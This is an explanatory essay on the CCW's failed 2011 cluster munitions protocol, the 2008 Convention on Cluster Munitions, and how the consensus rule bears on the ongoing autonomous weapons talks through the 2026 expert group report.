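# The failed 2011 cluster munitions protocol and the talks on autonomous weapons

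## The weapons convention, its consensus rule and the cluster munitions talks up to 2011

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its member states negotiated over a protocol on cluster munitions for four years, then rejected the draft in November 2011. By then, another group of states working outside the CCW had adopted the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans nearly all of these weapons. Since 2014 the CCW has also hosted talks on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, use sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons cite the cluster munitions talks as evidence that a forum in which any state can block a decision produces weak rules or none.

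### What cluster munitions do

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or artillery shell that scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. The weapon dates from the Second World War, and one container can hold hundreds of submunitions (Borrie 2008, *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*). During an attack, this spread endangers civilians because the bomblets fall on whoever is in the area.

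Submunitions that fail to explode can lie dormant for years until someone, often a child, disturbs them, as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Nations push for cluster bomb treaty* described. *WILPF report from the 2006 Review Conference* (Fihn and Harrison, 2006) gave a failure rate of 25 percent and a strike area of up to eight football fields. At that rate, a container of 200 submunitions would leave about 50 live ones on the ground. Rates differ a great deal between models, and much of the later diplomacy concerned whether newer models fail rarely enough to be acceptable. In early September 2006, AFP reported that bomblets had killed more than a dozen Lebanese since fighting in the Lebanon war stopped on 14 August, and that the United Nations expected clearance to take at least two years.

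### How the CCW takes decisions

The CCW is a framework treaty whose main text holds general provisions, while five protocols contain the bans and restrictions. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any member can propose a further protocol. A new protocol binds only the countries that ratify it, as the Arms Control Association notes, so a state that dislikes one can stay out. Under the consensus rule, that state can also stop all the others from adopting the protocol.

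Members meet once a year, and about every five years they hold a review conference, which can adopt protocols. Between these meetings, a Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work. Despite its name, the group is made up of state delegations, and the annual meeting or the review conference sets its mandate, according to the United Nations. A group with a mandate only to discuss a weapon has no authority to negotiate rules on it. Since the mandate needs consensus, opponents of a new protocol can stop it before drafting begins.

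Consensus here means "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority", according to a 2005 UN legal opinion cited in Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022). Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that this differs from unanimity, because a state can dislike parts of a text, put its reservations on record and still let the text through. Writing about another UN body, the Conference on Disarmament, they add that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects. A state that objects alone in public may therefore not be the only one opposed.

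The consensus rule has a weaker legal basis than delegates' adherence to it suggests. Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in a guest post for Disarmament Insight (2011) that the word "consensus" appears neither in Article 8 of the convention, which covers new protocols, nor in the rules of procedure, which refer back to Article 8. That article requires members to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted without a vote in 1980. Caughley concluded that a new protocol does need consensus, but that lesser decisions, such as which of two drafts to work from, do not.

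Elvira Rosert went further in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from the German peace research institute IFSH. Rosert wrote that delegates in 1980 did not vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The UN Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that such a failure to agree sets no rule for later votes, which would leave members free to choose a two-thirds majority instead. Members have nonetheless gone on treating consensus as binding. Although the legal argument may be right, a majority that introduced voting would risk driving away the military powers whose participation is the CCW's main attraction.

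### The refusal of 2006

CCW members had discussed cluster munitions since 2001, but only as part of the wider problem of explosive remnants of war. Those talks led in 2003 to Protocol V, which deals mainly with clearing unexploded weapons after a conflict and sets no specific limits on cluster munitions.

In July and August 2006, Israel used cluster munitions on a large scale in southern Lebanon. The Washington Times (2006) reported that this had given new momentum to talks on an accord. Belgium had already banned the weapon in February, and Norway had declared a moratorium in June, according to Human Rights Watch (2006). In October, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden submitted a proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument (2006) to the CCW's third review conference, which opened in Geneva on 7 November.

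Fihn and Harrison, who followed the conference for a women's peace organisation, reported that 27 states supported the proposal. By their account, the European Union then offered a weaker text, under which an expert group would draw up recommendations, and the United Kingdom offered a still weaker one, which provided for a single meeting of experts on how existing law applied. The United States, China, India, Japan, Australia and Russia backed the British version, which the US delegation called the only one it "could live with". The conference adopted it on 17 November. The official wording, in UN Geneva's *CCW Third Review Conference Adopts Final Declaration* (2006), provided for a meeting to "consider further" the application of existing humanitarian law, with a particular focus on cluster munitions, but contained no commitment to negotiate.

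Mexico called the mandate inadequate but said it did not want to block consensus as other delegations did. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 10th Meeting* (2008) notes that one unnamed delegation did not oppose the decision but "did not join the consensus" on it. Supporters of a stronger mandate could also have blocked consensus, but that would have left them with no mandate at all. They might not have won a majority vote either, since the 27 declared supporters were about a quarter of the CCW's 101 members at the time. Australia said it would have liked a consensus to negotiate, but that members were far from unanimous.

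Norway announced in its closing statement that it would hold a conference in Oslo to start work on a treaty outside the CCW. Campaigners applauded, and Mexico and the Holy See were sympathetic. Ireland, one of the six sponsors, said it would go on seeking an agreement within the CCW. The US delegate, Ronald Bettauer, was disappointed and argued that only the CCW could bring the producers and users of these munitions together with the defenders of humanitarian values.

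### The Oslo Process and the 2008 treaty

Forty-nine states met in Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them endorsed a declaration committing them to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The 46 included France, Germany and the United Kingdom, all users or producers of the weapon. DefenceTalk reported that Poland, Romania and Japan did not endorse the declaration.

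A core group of seven (Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru) ran the process and wrote the drafts. Further conferences followed in Lima (68 states), Vienna (138) and Wellington. Borrie recounts that the Oslo meeting had a Western bias, while the later, larger ones drew in many developing countries, including some with unexploded submunitions on their soil and some that had never joined the CCW. The Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of non-governmental organisations, took part throughout.

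Despite agreement on the goal, a loose group of mostly US allies, known as the "like-minded", wanted exemptions for weapons they owned or hoped to buy. Some of them argued that submunitions with self-destruct devices were safe enough. In Vienna, Norwegian researchers and a British bomb disposal expert challenged this argument with a study of one such model, the M85, which Israel had used in Lebanon. They combined test data with field surveys and concluded that the self-destruct feature did not make the weapon acceptable. According to Borrie, the study strongly affected the delegates.

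Only states that endorsed a second declaration, agreed in Wellington in February 2008, could take full part in the final negotiations in Dublin that May. The rules there allowed a two-thirds majority to settle matters of substance. Nobody called a vote, but the rule probably shaped the bargaining. In Wellington the like-minded states had fought hard to give their own proposals the same standing as the core group's draft. Borrie attributes this partly to their fear that the Dublin conference might go to a vote. The Irish president of the conference, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, told delegates at the outset that he hoped for consensus but that they would adopt a convention either way. On 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted it by acclamation.

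Under Article 1 of the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), each party undertakes never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, nor to help anyone else do so. Parties must destroy their stockpiles within eight years and clear contaminated land within ten, with extensions possible, and must assist victims. The definition leaves out a narrow class of weapon that meets five conditions together:

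- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each can detect and engage a single target
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

A self-destruct device alone is therefore not enough to escape the ban.

Article 21 lets parties take part in military operations alongside states that still use cluster munitions, a concession to US allies. It also obliges parties to promote the treaty's norms and to discourage other states from using the weapon.

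China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out of the Oslo Process. During the Dublin conference, Stephen Mull, a US State Department official, defended the American absence by saying that a treaty would not meet its humanitarian goal unless all the major producers and users agreed on rules. Borrie answered that the Oslo Process existed because those same states had failed to agree in the CCW.

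### The CCW talks from 2007 to August 2011

The CCW was still considering cluster munitions. In June 2007, four months after the Oslo declaration and one day before the expert meeting agreed in 2006, the US delegation told journalists that it now supported CCW negotiations on the weapons, though not a ban. It also said it had taken no position on how the negotiations should end. At the start of the review conference seven months earlier, it had seen no reason to work on cluster munitions at all. Borrie suggests that Washington may have wanted to prevent mass defections to the Oslo Process. *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36, treats the change as a reaction to Oslo and to the precedent of making rules outside the usual channels. Both sources favoured the ban, but the timing supports their explanations.

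In November 2007 CCW members agreed on a mandate to "negotiate a proposal" on the humanitarian impact of cluster munitions while balancing military and humanitarian considerations, which did not commit them to a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2007) responded that the Oslo Process was now the only viable approach. The mandate helped US allies inside the Oslo Process because it kept the United States in talks and gave them a fallback if the Oslo treaty turned out too strict. Russia accepted the mandate but said openly that it doubted there was a practical basis for negotiation and saw no need for new rules. China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Korea turned out to hold similar views.

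The talks made little progress. At the first session of 2008, in January, delegates produced a one-page working definition of a cluster munition that contained 40 square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording, and had more than 50 possible readings. In April the United States asked for time to finish reviewing its own policy. By July the Pentagon's position was that "blanket elimination" of cluster munitions was unacceptable. Members had set aside up to seven weeks for meetings in 2008, according to UNODA, but both 2008 and 2009 ended without an agreed text. Article 36 attributes the slow pace to most CCW members focusing on the Oslo talks. That explains 2008 better than 2009, when the Oslo treaty was already finished. The reluctance of Russia, China and others probably mattered at least as much.

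The talks picked up in 2010 under a new chair, Jesus Domingo of the Philippines. His main idea was to ban cluster munitions made before 1980 and restrict newer ones. Article 36 dates this idea to 2010, but the main prohibition in the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2010), of 31 August, did not include the 1980 date and relied on technical standards in an annex. By August 2011 the draft included the date.

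That November, members renewed the mandate for one more year, with three sessions in 2011 and a recommendation due at the fourth review conference in November of that year. At the first session, in February, Domingo told delegates that they must decide the fate of cluster munitions in the CCW that year, according to UN Geneva's *Une réunion d'experts s'est penchée sur les armes à sous-munitions* (2011).

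By 2011, 76 of the CCW's 119 members had also joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to Kimball in *CCW Review Conference Fails to Reach Consensus on Weak Cluster Munitions Protocol*. In 2006, a minority of states had asked for strong rules and the large producers had blocked them. In 2011, the large producers needed states that had already accepted a much stricter treaty to agree to their preferred text, and any of those states could object.

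On 20 July 2011 Austria, Mexico and Norway submitted a rival draft, written in general terms and without a definition of cluster munitions. They offered it as a compromise that members on both sides of the 2008 ban could accept. Steve Goose, who spoke for the Cluster Munition Coalition at the last session in August, preferred this draft to the chair's text because it called for destroying all stockpiles and ending all transfers. But he said in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Cluster Munitions Alternative Draft Protocol* (2011) that the coalition could not support it as new law because it lacked firm obligations with deadlines.

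Much of the August session dealt with what the 1980 date would achieve. The US delegation said that the protocol would immediately prohibit more than two million American cluster munitions. Experts from the UN Development Programme replied that weapons of that age were mostly obsolete and that their owners would soon have to destroy them anyway. Goose counted five cases of use since the 2008 treaty, by Libya, Thailand, the United States, Georgia and Russia. He said that all the munitions involved dated from after 1980, though in Russia's case this was the coalition's belief. The American figure and the objections to it can all be true. Two million is a large number of weapons to give up, but it is a poor measure of civilian safety if armies were unlikely to fire them again.

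Alexander Kmentt, Austria's director of disarmament, objected for a different reason. He argued that the text would make the use of cluster munitions legitimate again. Not every party to the 2008 ban agreed. Lithuania said in September that the largest producers and users were not ready to join the ban, and that a CCW agreement would be an important further step.

The session closed on 26 August without agreement, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Cluster Bomb Protocol's Status Uncertain*, and both drafts remained open for negotiation in November. No government had said outright that it would block the chair's text. Norway had come close in February, when it told the group that it could not support a protocol with lower standards than the 2008 treaty, and Austria and Mexico had made similar statements.

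## What the draft protocol would have banned and allowed, and how it was rejected

The Fourth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 14 November 2011, and its main business was Domingo's draft. Eric Danon, the French ambassador who chaired the committee handling the text, issued revised versions on 18 and 22 November. Both kept 1980 as the dividing line between banned and regulated munitions.

### The bans and the exceptions

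Article 4 of the June 2011 United Nations text would have banned parties from using, acquiring, stockpiling or keeping cluster munitions produced before 1 January 1980. Article 5 would have extended the ban to newer munitions, and to developing and producing them, but exempted every type listed in Technical Annex B.

A weapon qualified for Annex B if its submunitions had at least one safeguard against remaining live on the ground. The safeguard could be a self-destruct mechanism, a second fuze that did the same job, a mechanism that neutralised the submunition, or a part, such as a battery, that ran down and left it inoperable. The safeguard had to work "effectively", but the annex set no maximum failure rate. Annex B also exempted three specialised types: anti-ship weapons, heavy anti-runway weapons, and weapons that carried fewer than ten submunitions and were fired along a line of sight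 at a single target.

Technical Annex A listed munitions that fell outside the protocol, among them smoke and flare dispensers and anti-aircraft munitions. It also repeated the 2008 treaty's five conditions for excluding a weapon from its definition of a cluster munition. The June version of the list included any cluster munition that left no more than 1 percent of its submunitions unexploded in its intended operating conditions.

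A state that could not meet the Article 5 standards immediately could have deferred the ban on use and stockpiling for up to eight years, then extended the deferral by up to four. The period would have run from the protocol's entry into force, so a state that joined late would have had less time. During the deferral, a state could have kept using cluster munitions with no safeguard if its highest-ranking commander in the area or a political authority approved. States could not have deferred the bans on production and transfer.

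| Weapon | Draft Protocol VI, as revised by 23 November 2011 | 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all five conditions, any date | Outside the protocol | Outside the definition |
| Any other, made before 1980 | Banned on entry into force | Banned |
| Any other, made from 1980, with a safeguard | Allowed | Banned |
| Any other, made from 1980, at most 1 percent unexploded | Allowed | Banned |
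| Any other, made from 1980, meeting no Annex B standard | Banned, after a deferral of up to 12 years | Banned |

The remaining duties resembled those of the 2008 treaty but had looser terms. Parties could not transfer pre-1980 munitions or newer ones that failed the Annex B standards. They could transfer qualifying munitions from the 1980s only under existing security agreements. They had to clear contaminated land within ten years of the end of hostilities, with renewable extensions of up to five years. For land already contaminated when a state joined, the ten-year limit applied only "to the extent possible". Victims were to receive medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support and help with social and economic inclusion. States had to start destroying banned stocks once the ban applied to them but had no deadline for finishing, whereas the 2008 treaty allows eight years.

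### What the November revisions changed

On 18 November Danon limited use during the deferral period to the defence of a state's territory, including under existing security agreements. The Cluster Munition Coalition objected that this restricted very little, because such agreements could cover joint operations abroad, like the one in Afghanistan.

Danon also moved the 1 percent clause from Annex A to Annex B. Weapons that met it would now fall under the protocol, and their owners would have to report how they had measured the failure rate, but armies could still use them indefinitely. The coalition described this as the main American concession, but pointed out that drafts before September 2010 had put the clause in the same place and that the US Sensor Fuzed Weapon, which depended on it, would remain legal. The draft also added duties to mark contaminated areas and warn civilians about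 them.

The second revision, which the United Nations issued on 23 November, added a ban on attacking civilians, a rule that already bound every state. It dropped the word "prevent" from the general duty to prevent and alleviate suffering. A clause on future talks committed parties to "endeavour to agree" on comprehensive prohibitions and restrictions, in line with other relevant "and applicable" agreements. The Cluster Munition Coalition wondered whether "applicable" was an attempt to exclude the 2008 treaty.

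In Goose (2011), *Statement on the Chair's Second Revised Draft CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions*, the coalition's spokesman called the new text a regression. That was too harsh, because the coalition's own clause-by-clause analysis found some small improvements, such as the removal of a reference to "military requirements" from the rule on new designs. Goose was more justified in saying that all the main faults remained, since an army could still use the same weapons for the same number of years.

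### Two weapons under the text

Soraj Ghulam Habib was ten when a BLU-97 submunition exploded near his home in Herat, Afghanistan, and he lost both legs. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Global public outcry at plans to allow use of cluster bombs* (2011) named the BLU-97 as a weapon that the draft would allow. Whether it would depended on the munition's date and fuze. The protocol would have banned any BLU-97 made before 1980 as soon as it took effect. States could have used later ones for up to 12 years if they lacked a safeguard, and indefinitely if they had one. The claim is therefore right for any BLU-97 made from 1980 on, but it does not distinguish temporary permission from permanent permission.

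The SMArt 155 is a German artillery shell whose submunitions use sensors to find a target. According to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, the US defence official William Lietzau cited it and the French-Swedish BONUS on 16 November as proof that the 2008 treaty does not ban all cluster munitions. He was right in the everyday sense of the term, but the treaty allows these weapons by defining them as something else. Annex A of the draft used the same five conditions as the treaty, so a shell exempt from the treaty was also exempt from the draft. The only difference was a sentence added in November, under which states "should" keep the failure rate of such munitions as low as military requirements permitted.

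The 2008 treaty bans submunitions like the Israeli M85, which has a self-destruct device. Because of that device, the draft would have let states keep and use any M85 made from 1980 on indefinitely, whatever its failure rate in combat. The coalition noted that the M85's advertised failure rate was below 1 percent, but that more than 10 percent had failed in Lebanon.

### The case for the draft

Phillip Spector, who led the US delegation, set out the main argument for the protocol on the opening day in *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol* (Spector, 2011). He said that the major users and producers held 85 to 90 percent of the world's stocks and were not in a position to join the 2008 treaty, so only a CCW protocol could bind them. The 1980 rule would ban more than 2 million of the over 6 million munitions in the American stockpile, and the safeguard requirement would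 later remove most of the remaining operational stock.

Other countries with cluster munitions said they would have to give up a great deal. Russia said the protocol would ban millions of its munitions, and Vladimir Yermakov of its delegation said compliance would cost producers billions of dollars. Spector said Ukraine would lose more than a third of its stockpile of nearly 700,000 tons, and Ukraine's delegate later put the share at over 60 percent. China supported the draft at least tacitly, according to Arms Control Today.

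Nobody outside these governments could check most of the numbers. In a statement to the conference, available on the Human Rights Watch website, Goose said the figure of 85 to 90 percent had no known basis, because Russia, China, India, Israel and others had not disclosed the size of their stocks. He also disputed Spector's claim that the 1980 rule would ban more American munitions than the 2008 treaty had banned for all its members together. He said those members had held close to 200 million submunitions, while the United States would give up 100 million. Spector was comparing whole munitions, however, so Goose's figures do not directly contradict his claim.

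India and Israel based their arguments on existing law. In Mehta (2011), *Statement by Ambassador Sujata Mehta*, India said that using cluster munitions was lawful if an army followed humanitarian law, and that the protocol would have supplied common standards where none existed. Israel's delegate said that states outside the 2008 treaty faced no specific limits on these weapons, so for them the draft could not be a step backwards.

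Some members of the 2008 ban agreed that the draft was worth having. Australia said in Kimpton (2011), *Cluster Munitions Protocol*, that the draft could have set useful minimum standards for the states that owned the weapons while the ban continued to gain members. Danon, speaking for France on the last day, estimated that the protocol would affect four to five times as many munitions as the 2008 treaty alone. He defended the 1980 date as a way to eliminate first-generation cluster munitions, which could not destroy or neutralise themselves. He also rejected the charge that regulating a weapon legitimises it, arguing that a cap on gas emissions does not make pollution below the cap legitimate.

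### The case against it

Opponents doubted that banning cluster munitions made before 1980 would protect anyone. Goose, like the UN experts in August, considered these munitions mostly obsolete. He added that armies would prefer the newer ones, which made up roughly two-thirds of the stocks in question. Steffen Kongstad, the head of Norway's delegation, cited findings from UN field organisations and campaign groups that 90 percent of cluster munition victims were civilians, regardless of when the weapons were made.

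Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accepted that the 1980 rule should lead to the destruction of old stocks. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 3rd meeting* (2012), he objected to letting states use all post-1980 munitions for up to 12 years, and those with a single safety feature indefinitely, even though such weapons often failed. He expected governments to make long-term investments in munitions with only one safety feature. This is the hardest objection to the draft to answer, because armies would still be buying these weapons after every deadline in the protocol had passed.

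Campaigners also argued that the United States would gain credit for rules weaker than its own. A 2008 Pentagon policy barred the use of munitions with a failure rate above 1 percent after 2018, whereas a full deferral under the protocol would have lasted until at least 2023. But the United States could change its own policy alone, and the protocol's weaker standard would have been harder to abandon.

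The legal objection was that no humanitarian treaty had ever set a lower standard than one states had already adopted for the same weapon. Human Rights Watch (2011) warned that such a precedent could weaken later treaties, and Ecuador called it unacceptable. Israel's reply has merit here, since the draft would have added duties for countries that the 2008 treaty did not bind. An explicit clause in Article 1 would also have left the obligations of that treaty's members unchanged.

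The dispute over legitimacy was harder to settle. Goose described the draft as "explicit legal authorization" for most of the world's stocks. The articles granted no such right, and states outside the 2008 treaty needed no permission to use the weapons. But it was reasonable to fear that the protocol would make their use easier to defend politically. A government accused of using a banned weapon could have answered that its munitions complied with a UN protocol that members of the 2008 treaty had approved. Danon's comparison with emissions does not address this concern, because no treaty had already banned the gases outright, as the 2008 treaty had banned cluster munitions.

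Some delegations in Geneva referred to the alternative draft from Austria, Mexico and Norway, but they never actively debated it. Germany, which was prepared to work with Domingo's text, wanted to borrow parts of the alternative. On 1 November, US senators Jon Kyl and Richard Lugar had urged Secretary of State Hillary Clinton to resist pressure to accept the alternative draft.

Some critics of the chair's text were outside the pro-ban group. Pakistan, which produced cluster munitions and had not joined the 2008 treaty, complained on 15 November of arbitrary dates and unfair technical provisions that gave some countries a commercial advantage. Ireland, a party to the treaty, accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation but disliked the long deferral and the 1980 limit. Its government later told the Oireachtas (2012), the Irish parliament, that it had seen value in strong, binding rules for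 states unable to join the ban. Canada said that members had not reached consensus and should put the issue aside.

Britain had earlier shown some support for a protocol, but its delegation stayed silent throughout the official sessions, according to Article 36's *CCW Review Conference ends with rejection of US-backed proposal for Protocol*. The group saw the silence as reinforcing Britain's commitment to the ban, but Britain may equally have wanted to avoid opposing the United States in public.

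### The last afternoon

Delegates met for the final session at 4.30 p.m. on Friday 25 November. When they reached decision 1, on adopting the protocol, Spector proposed amendments, which the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) lists. He said many states had worried that the text might be read as authorising use. The United States therefore proposed striking the word "use" from the main prohibitions in Articles 4 and 5 and from the deferral clause, and deleting the limits on use during the deferral period. The protocol would then regulate matters other than use for states unable to join the 2008 treaty.

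The amendments removed the wording that looked most like permission, but they also removed the ban on using pre-1980 munitions. States would still have had to give those weapons up, because the bans on stockpiling and keeping them remained. During a deferral, a state would not have needed even a senior commander's approval to use newer munitions that failed the standards. The amendments also deleted the duties to improve accuracy and to review whether stocks were needed.

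Ecuador's delegate called the changes modest and said there had never been consensus on the text. Costa Rica asked for a break so the draft's critics could confer, and Australia supported the request. The meeting stopped at 5.25 p.m. and resumed 50 minutes later. Danon then described the removal of "use" as a genuine and very important concession.

Costa Rica's delegate, Guillermet-Fernández, then spoke for 50 states, including his own. They regretted receiving amendments only hours before the end. He said the new text would allow continued production of munitions known to cause unacceptable harm and would not regulate their use in any way. It therefore did not have consensus.

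Costa Rica had just spoken against adoption on behalf of 50 countries, but the conference president, Ganev of Bulgaria, still asked whether any party opposed adoption with the American amendments. The delegate of Honduras was surprised by the question after that statement, which Norway, Uruguay, Austria and Ecuador confirmed they supported. Mexico suggested that the president declare that there was no consensus instead of asking all 50 countries to repeat themselves. Nigeria's representative remarked that, in a less enlightened setting, the question might sound like a call for anyone willing to oppose the United States to stand up. Ganev then proposed deleting decision 1 from the final document, and the conference agreed without a vote.

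Arms Control Today reported that more than 50 of the CCW's 114 parties had voiced opposition, but the summary record does not support that count. It lists 49 countries besides Costa Rica. One of them, Nigeria, attended as an observer, and Israel's delegate said the coalition included other states that had not joined the CCW, so fewer than 50 of the listed objectors were parties. Other opponents were not on the list. Switzerland said separately that it could not support the draft, and New Zealand, which had signed a similar joint statement by 29 states at the start of the conference, saw "clearly no consensus".

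Poland's delegate complained of "obstructionism" by 50 states that were not even a majority. Israel said the blocking group had brought in countries that had never attended a meeting of the expert group, and others whose travel the CCW's sponsorship programme had paid for, to support a few states determined to prevent any agreement. It also said those few had played only a minor part in negotiating the 2008 treaty, which is doubtful because Austria, Mexico and Norway were in the core group that drafted it. The rest of Israel's complaint may be accurate, but it did not affect the result, because under the consensus rule Norway's objection alone would have been enough to block the protocol.

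The conference set no mandate for further work on cluster munitions. The US delegation said that it was deeply disappointed, that the United States would continue to apply its own voluntary policy, and that other countries should take similar steps.

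## The claim that a consensus forum produces weak rules on autonomous weapons or none

*An Agenda for Action*, which Bonnie Docherty wrote for Human Rights Watch in 2022, makes a detailed case against negotiating on autonomous weapons in the CCW. Steve Goose, who spoke for the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2011, helped to edit it. Docherty argued that the consensus rule reduces any agreement to the "lowest common denominator" and favours powerful states, because they can veto freely while smaller ones risk alienating their allies. Docherty expected the CCW to produce a voluntary commitment at best.

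Docherty called consensus the primary difficulty but named three others: members had no common purpose, they set no deadlines, and some of them tried to shut out non-governmental organisations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of such organisations, has emphasised the veto more. After the 2021 review conference, its spokeswoman Isabelle Jones accused the United States, Russia and others of using consensus to "hold the majority of states hostage", according to *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (Klare, 2022). In a later statement, the coalition welcomed UN talks in New York as a forum that "cannot be stymied by abuse of consensus".

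When these campaigners mention cluster munitions, they appear to cite the 2006 refusal and the Oslo Process more often than the 2011 failure. Docherty's history covers the 2003 protocol, the 2006 refusal and Oslo, but doesn't describe the draft that failed in 2011. It comes closest when it says that the CCW "failed to produce any regulations whatsoever on cluster munitions". In a commentary on the 2021 review conference, Human Rights Watch again held up the 2008 treaty as a model and did not mention 2011. Goose knew the 2011 talks at first hand, so ignorance cannot explain the omission. The 2006 refusal is an easier story to tell because in that case the opponents of strong rules did the blocking.

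The 2011 failure did not turn campaigners against the CCW at the time, either. In November 2013 Mary Wareham, then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, welcomed a plan to discuss autonomous weapons there and said it could lead to a sixth protocol (Wareham, 2013, *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement*). The campaigners' later pessimism therefore probably comes more from the autonomous weapons talks than from the failure on cluster munitions.

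### Landmines, blinding lasers and explosive remnants

Landmines are the campaigners' best example. In 1996 the CCW's first review conference tightened its protocol on mines but did not ban antipersonnel mines, although several UN agencies and the ICRC wanted a total ban. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister at the time, later said that consensus had left the talks "held hostage to the position of the most recalcitrant members". Seventy-five states met in Ottawa in October 1996 to plan a ban, and the process they began produced the Mine Ban Treaty in September 1997.

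In 1995, the same review conference had also adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons. People often cite it as a ban that came before any army had used the weapon, and 111 states had joined by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Consensus did not prevent a strong rule here, probably because no state with a veto had come to depend on these lasers. Autonomous weapons are further along than the lasers were. By November 2026, activists were saying that drones able to strike on their own had already appeared in a few conflict zones, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

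The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war falls in between. Its duties are binding, but Docherty criticized it for not addressing the effects of cluster munitions during an attack. CCW members have not adopted a protocol since.

This record contradicts the claim that consensus can only produce weak rules or none. It fits the narrower claim that CCW members agree on strong rules when the main military powers have little to lose. That is still discouraging for supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons, because Russia and the United States are both developing these weapons.

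The treaties made outside the CCW are also weaker evidence for voting than they seem. The landmine talks and the Oslo Process both allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, but nobody called a vote in either. Both also reserved full participation in the final talks for states already committed to a new treaty, which kept most opponents out. Docherty argued that the prospect of a vote made delegations more flexible. That is plausible, but in neither case can the effect of the voting rule be separated from the effect of the opponents' absence. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a clearer case because one state voted against it, which would have blocked it under consensus.

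### Who used the veto in 2006 and in 2011

Opponents of strong rules on cluster munitions used the veto in 2006, and supporters of the 2008 ban used it in 2011 to stop a text they considered too weak.

The consensus rule, which campaigners blame for weak law, helped them block the weak draft protocol on cluster munitions in 2011. Without it, they might have lost. If about 50 of the CCW's 114 to 119 members had voted against the draft and all the rest in favour, it would have received around 57 percent of the votes, enough for a simple majority but not for a two-thirds majority. Abstentions could have changed either result.

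The stronger mandate proposed in 2006 might have failed in a vote too, so its failure doesn't show that a minority blocked the majority either. Docherty's point about smaller states is more convincing. In 2011 they objected as a group of 50, which must have made it easier for each of them to oppose the United States.

States that blocked the draft protocol in 2011 could fall back on the 2008 treaty. No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, so blocking a weak text would leave its opponents with nothing in its place. Before the November 2026 review conference, the coalition Stop Killer Robots nevertheless called any mandate for less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject", according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

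### The autonomous weapons talks from 2013 to 2025

The 2013 mandate allowed only discussion. CCW members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts at the fifth review conference, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

By the sixth review conference, in December 2021, most members wanted a legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch reported that Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one. The conference told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022. Switzerland and 15 other states responded that countries should invoke consensus to protect their positions only "responsibly and seldom".

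The European powers were divided. In July 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons. Britain had suggested a manual on how existing law applies. The United States, with Britain and four other allies, had proposed a list of principles and good practices.

Russia used procedural objections as well as arguments. In March 2022 it refused to adopt the expert group's agenda because its representatives could not travel to Geneva. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days and forced the group to meet informally for the other three. In November 2024 Russia's demand for limits on observers forced the CCW to hold its whole annual meeting informally, as Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. Reaching Critical Will,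 a disarmament monitoring project, reported that the next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes.

Between these disputes, members agreed in 2023 on a more specific task for the expert group, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" by 2026. The group's Dutch chair drafted the elements and revised them after each round of comments, and support for using them in treaty talks grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later there were 76, including 70 CCW members, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 70 members were a majority of the convention's 128 parties but less than two-thirds. Automated Decision Research also counted 130 states that favoured a binding instrument in general, including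 some outside the CCW.

### The report of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari called it a significant diplomatic breakthrough because states had finally agreed on the elements of an instrument. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

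Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari warned that the new wording might cover much looser networks, in which a sensor spots a target, a second system confirms it and a third fires. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it could include equipment that nobody built as part of a weapon. The chair thought both versions meant the same thing, so states had agreed on the wording without settling what it covers.

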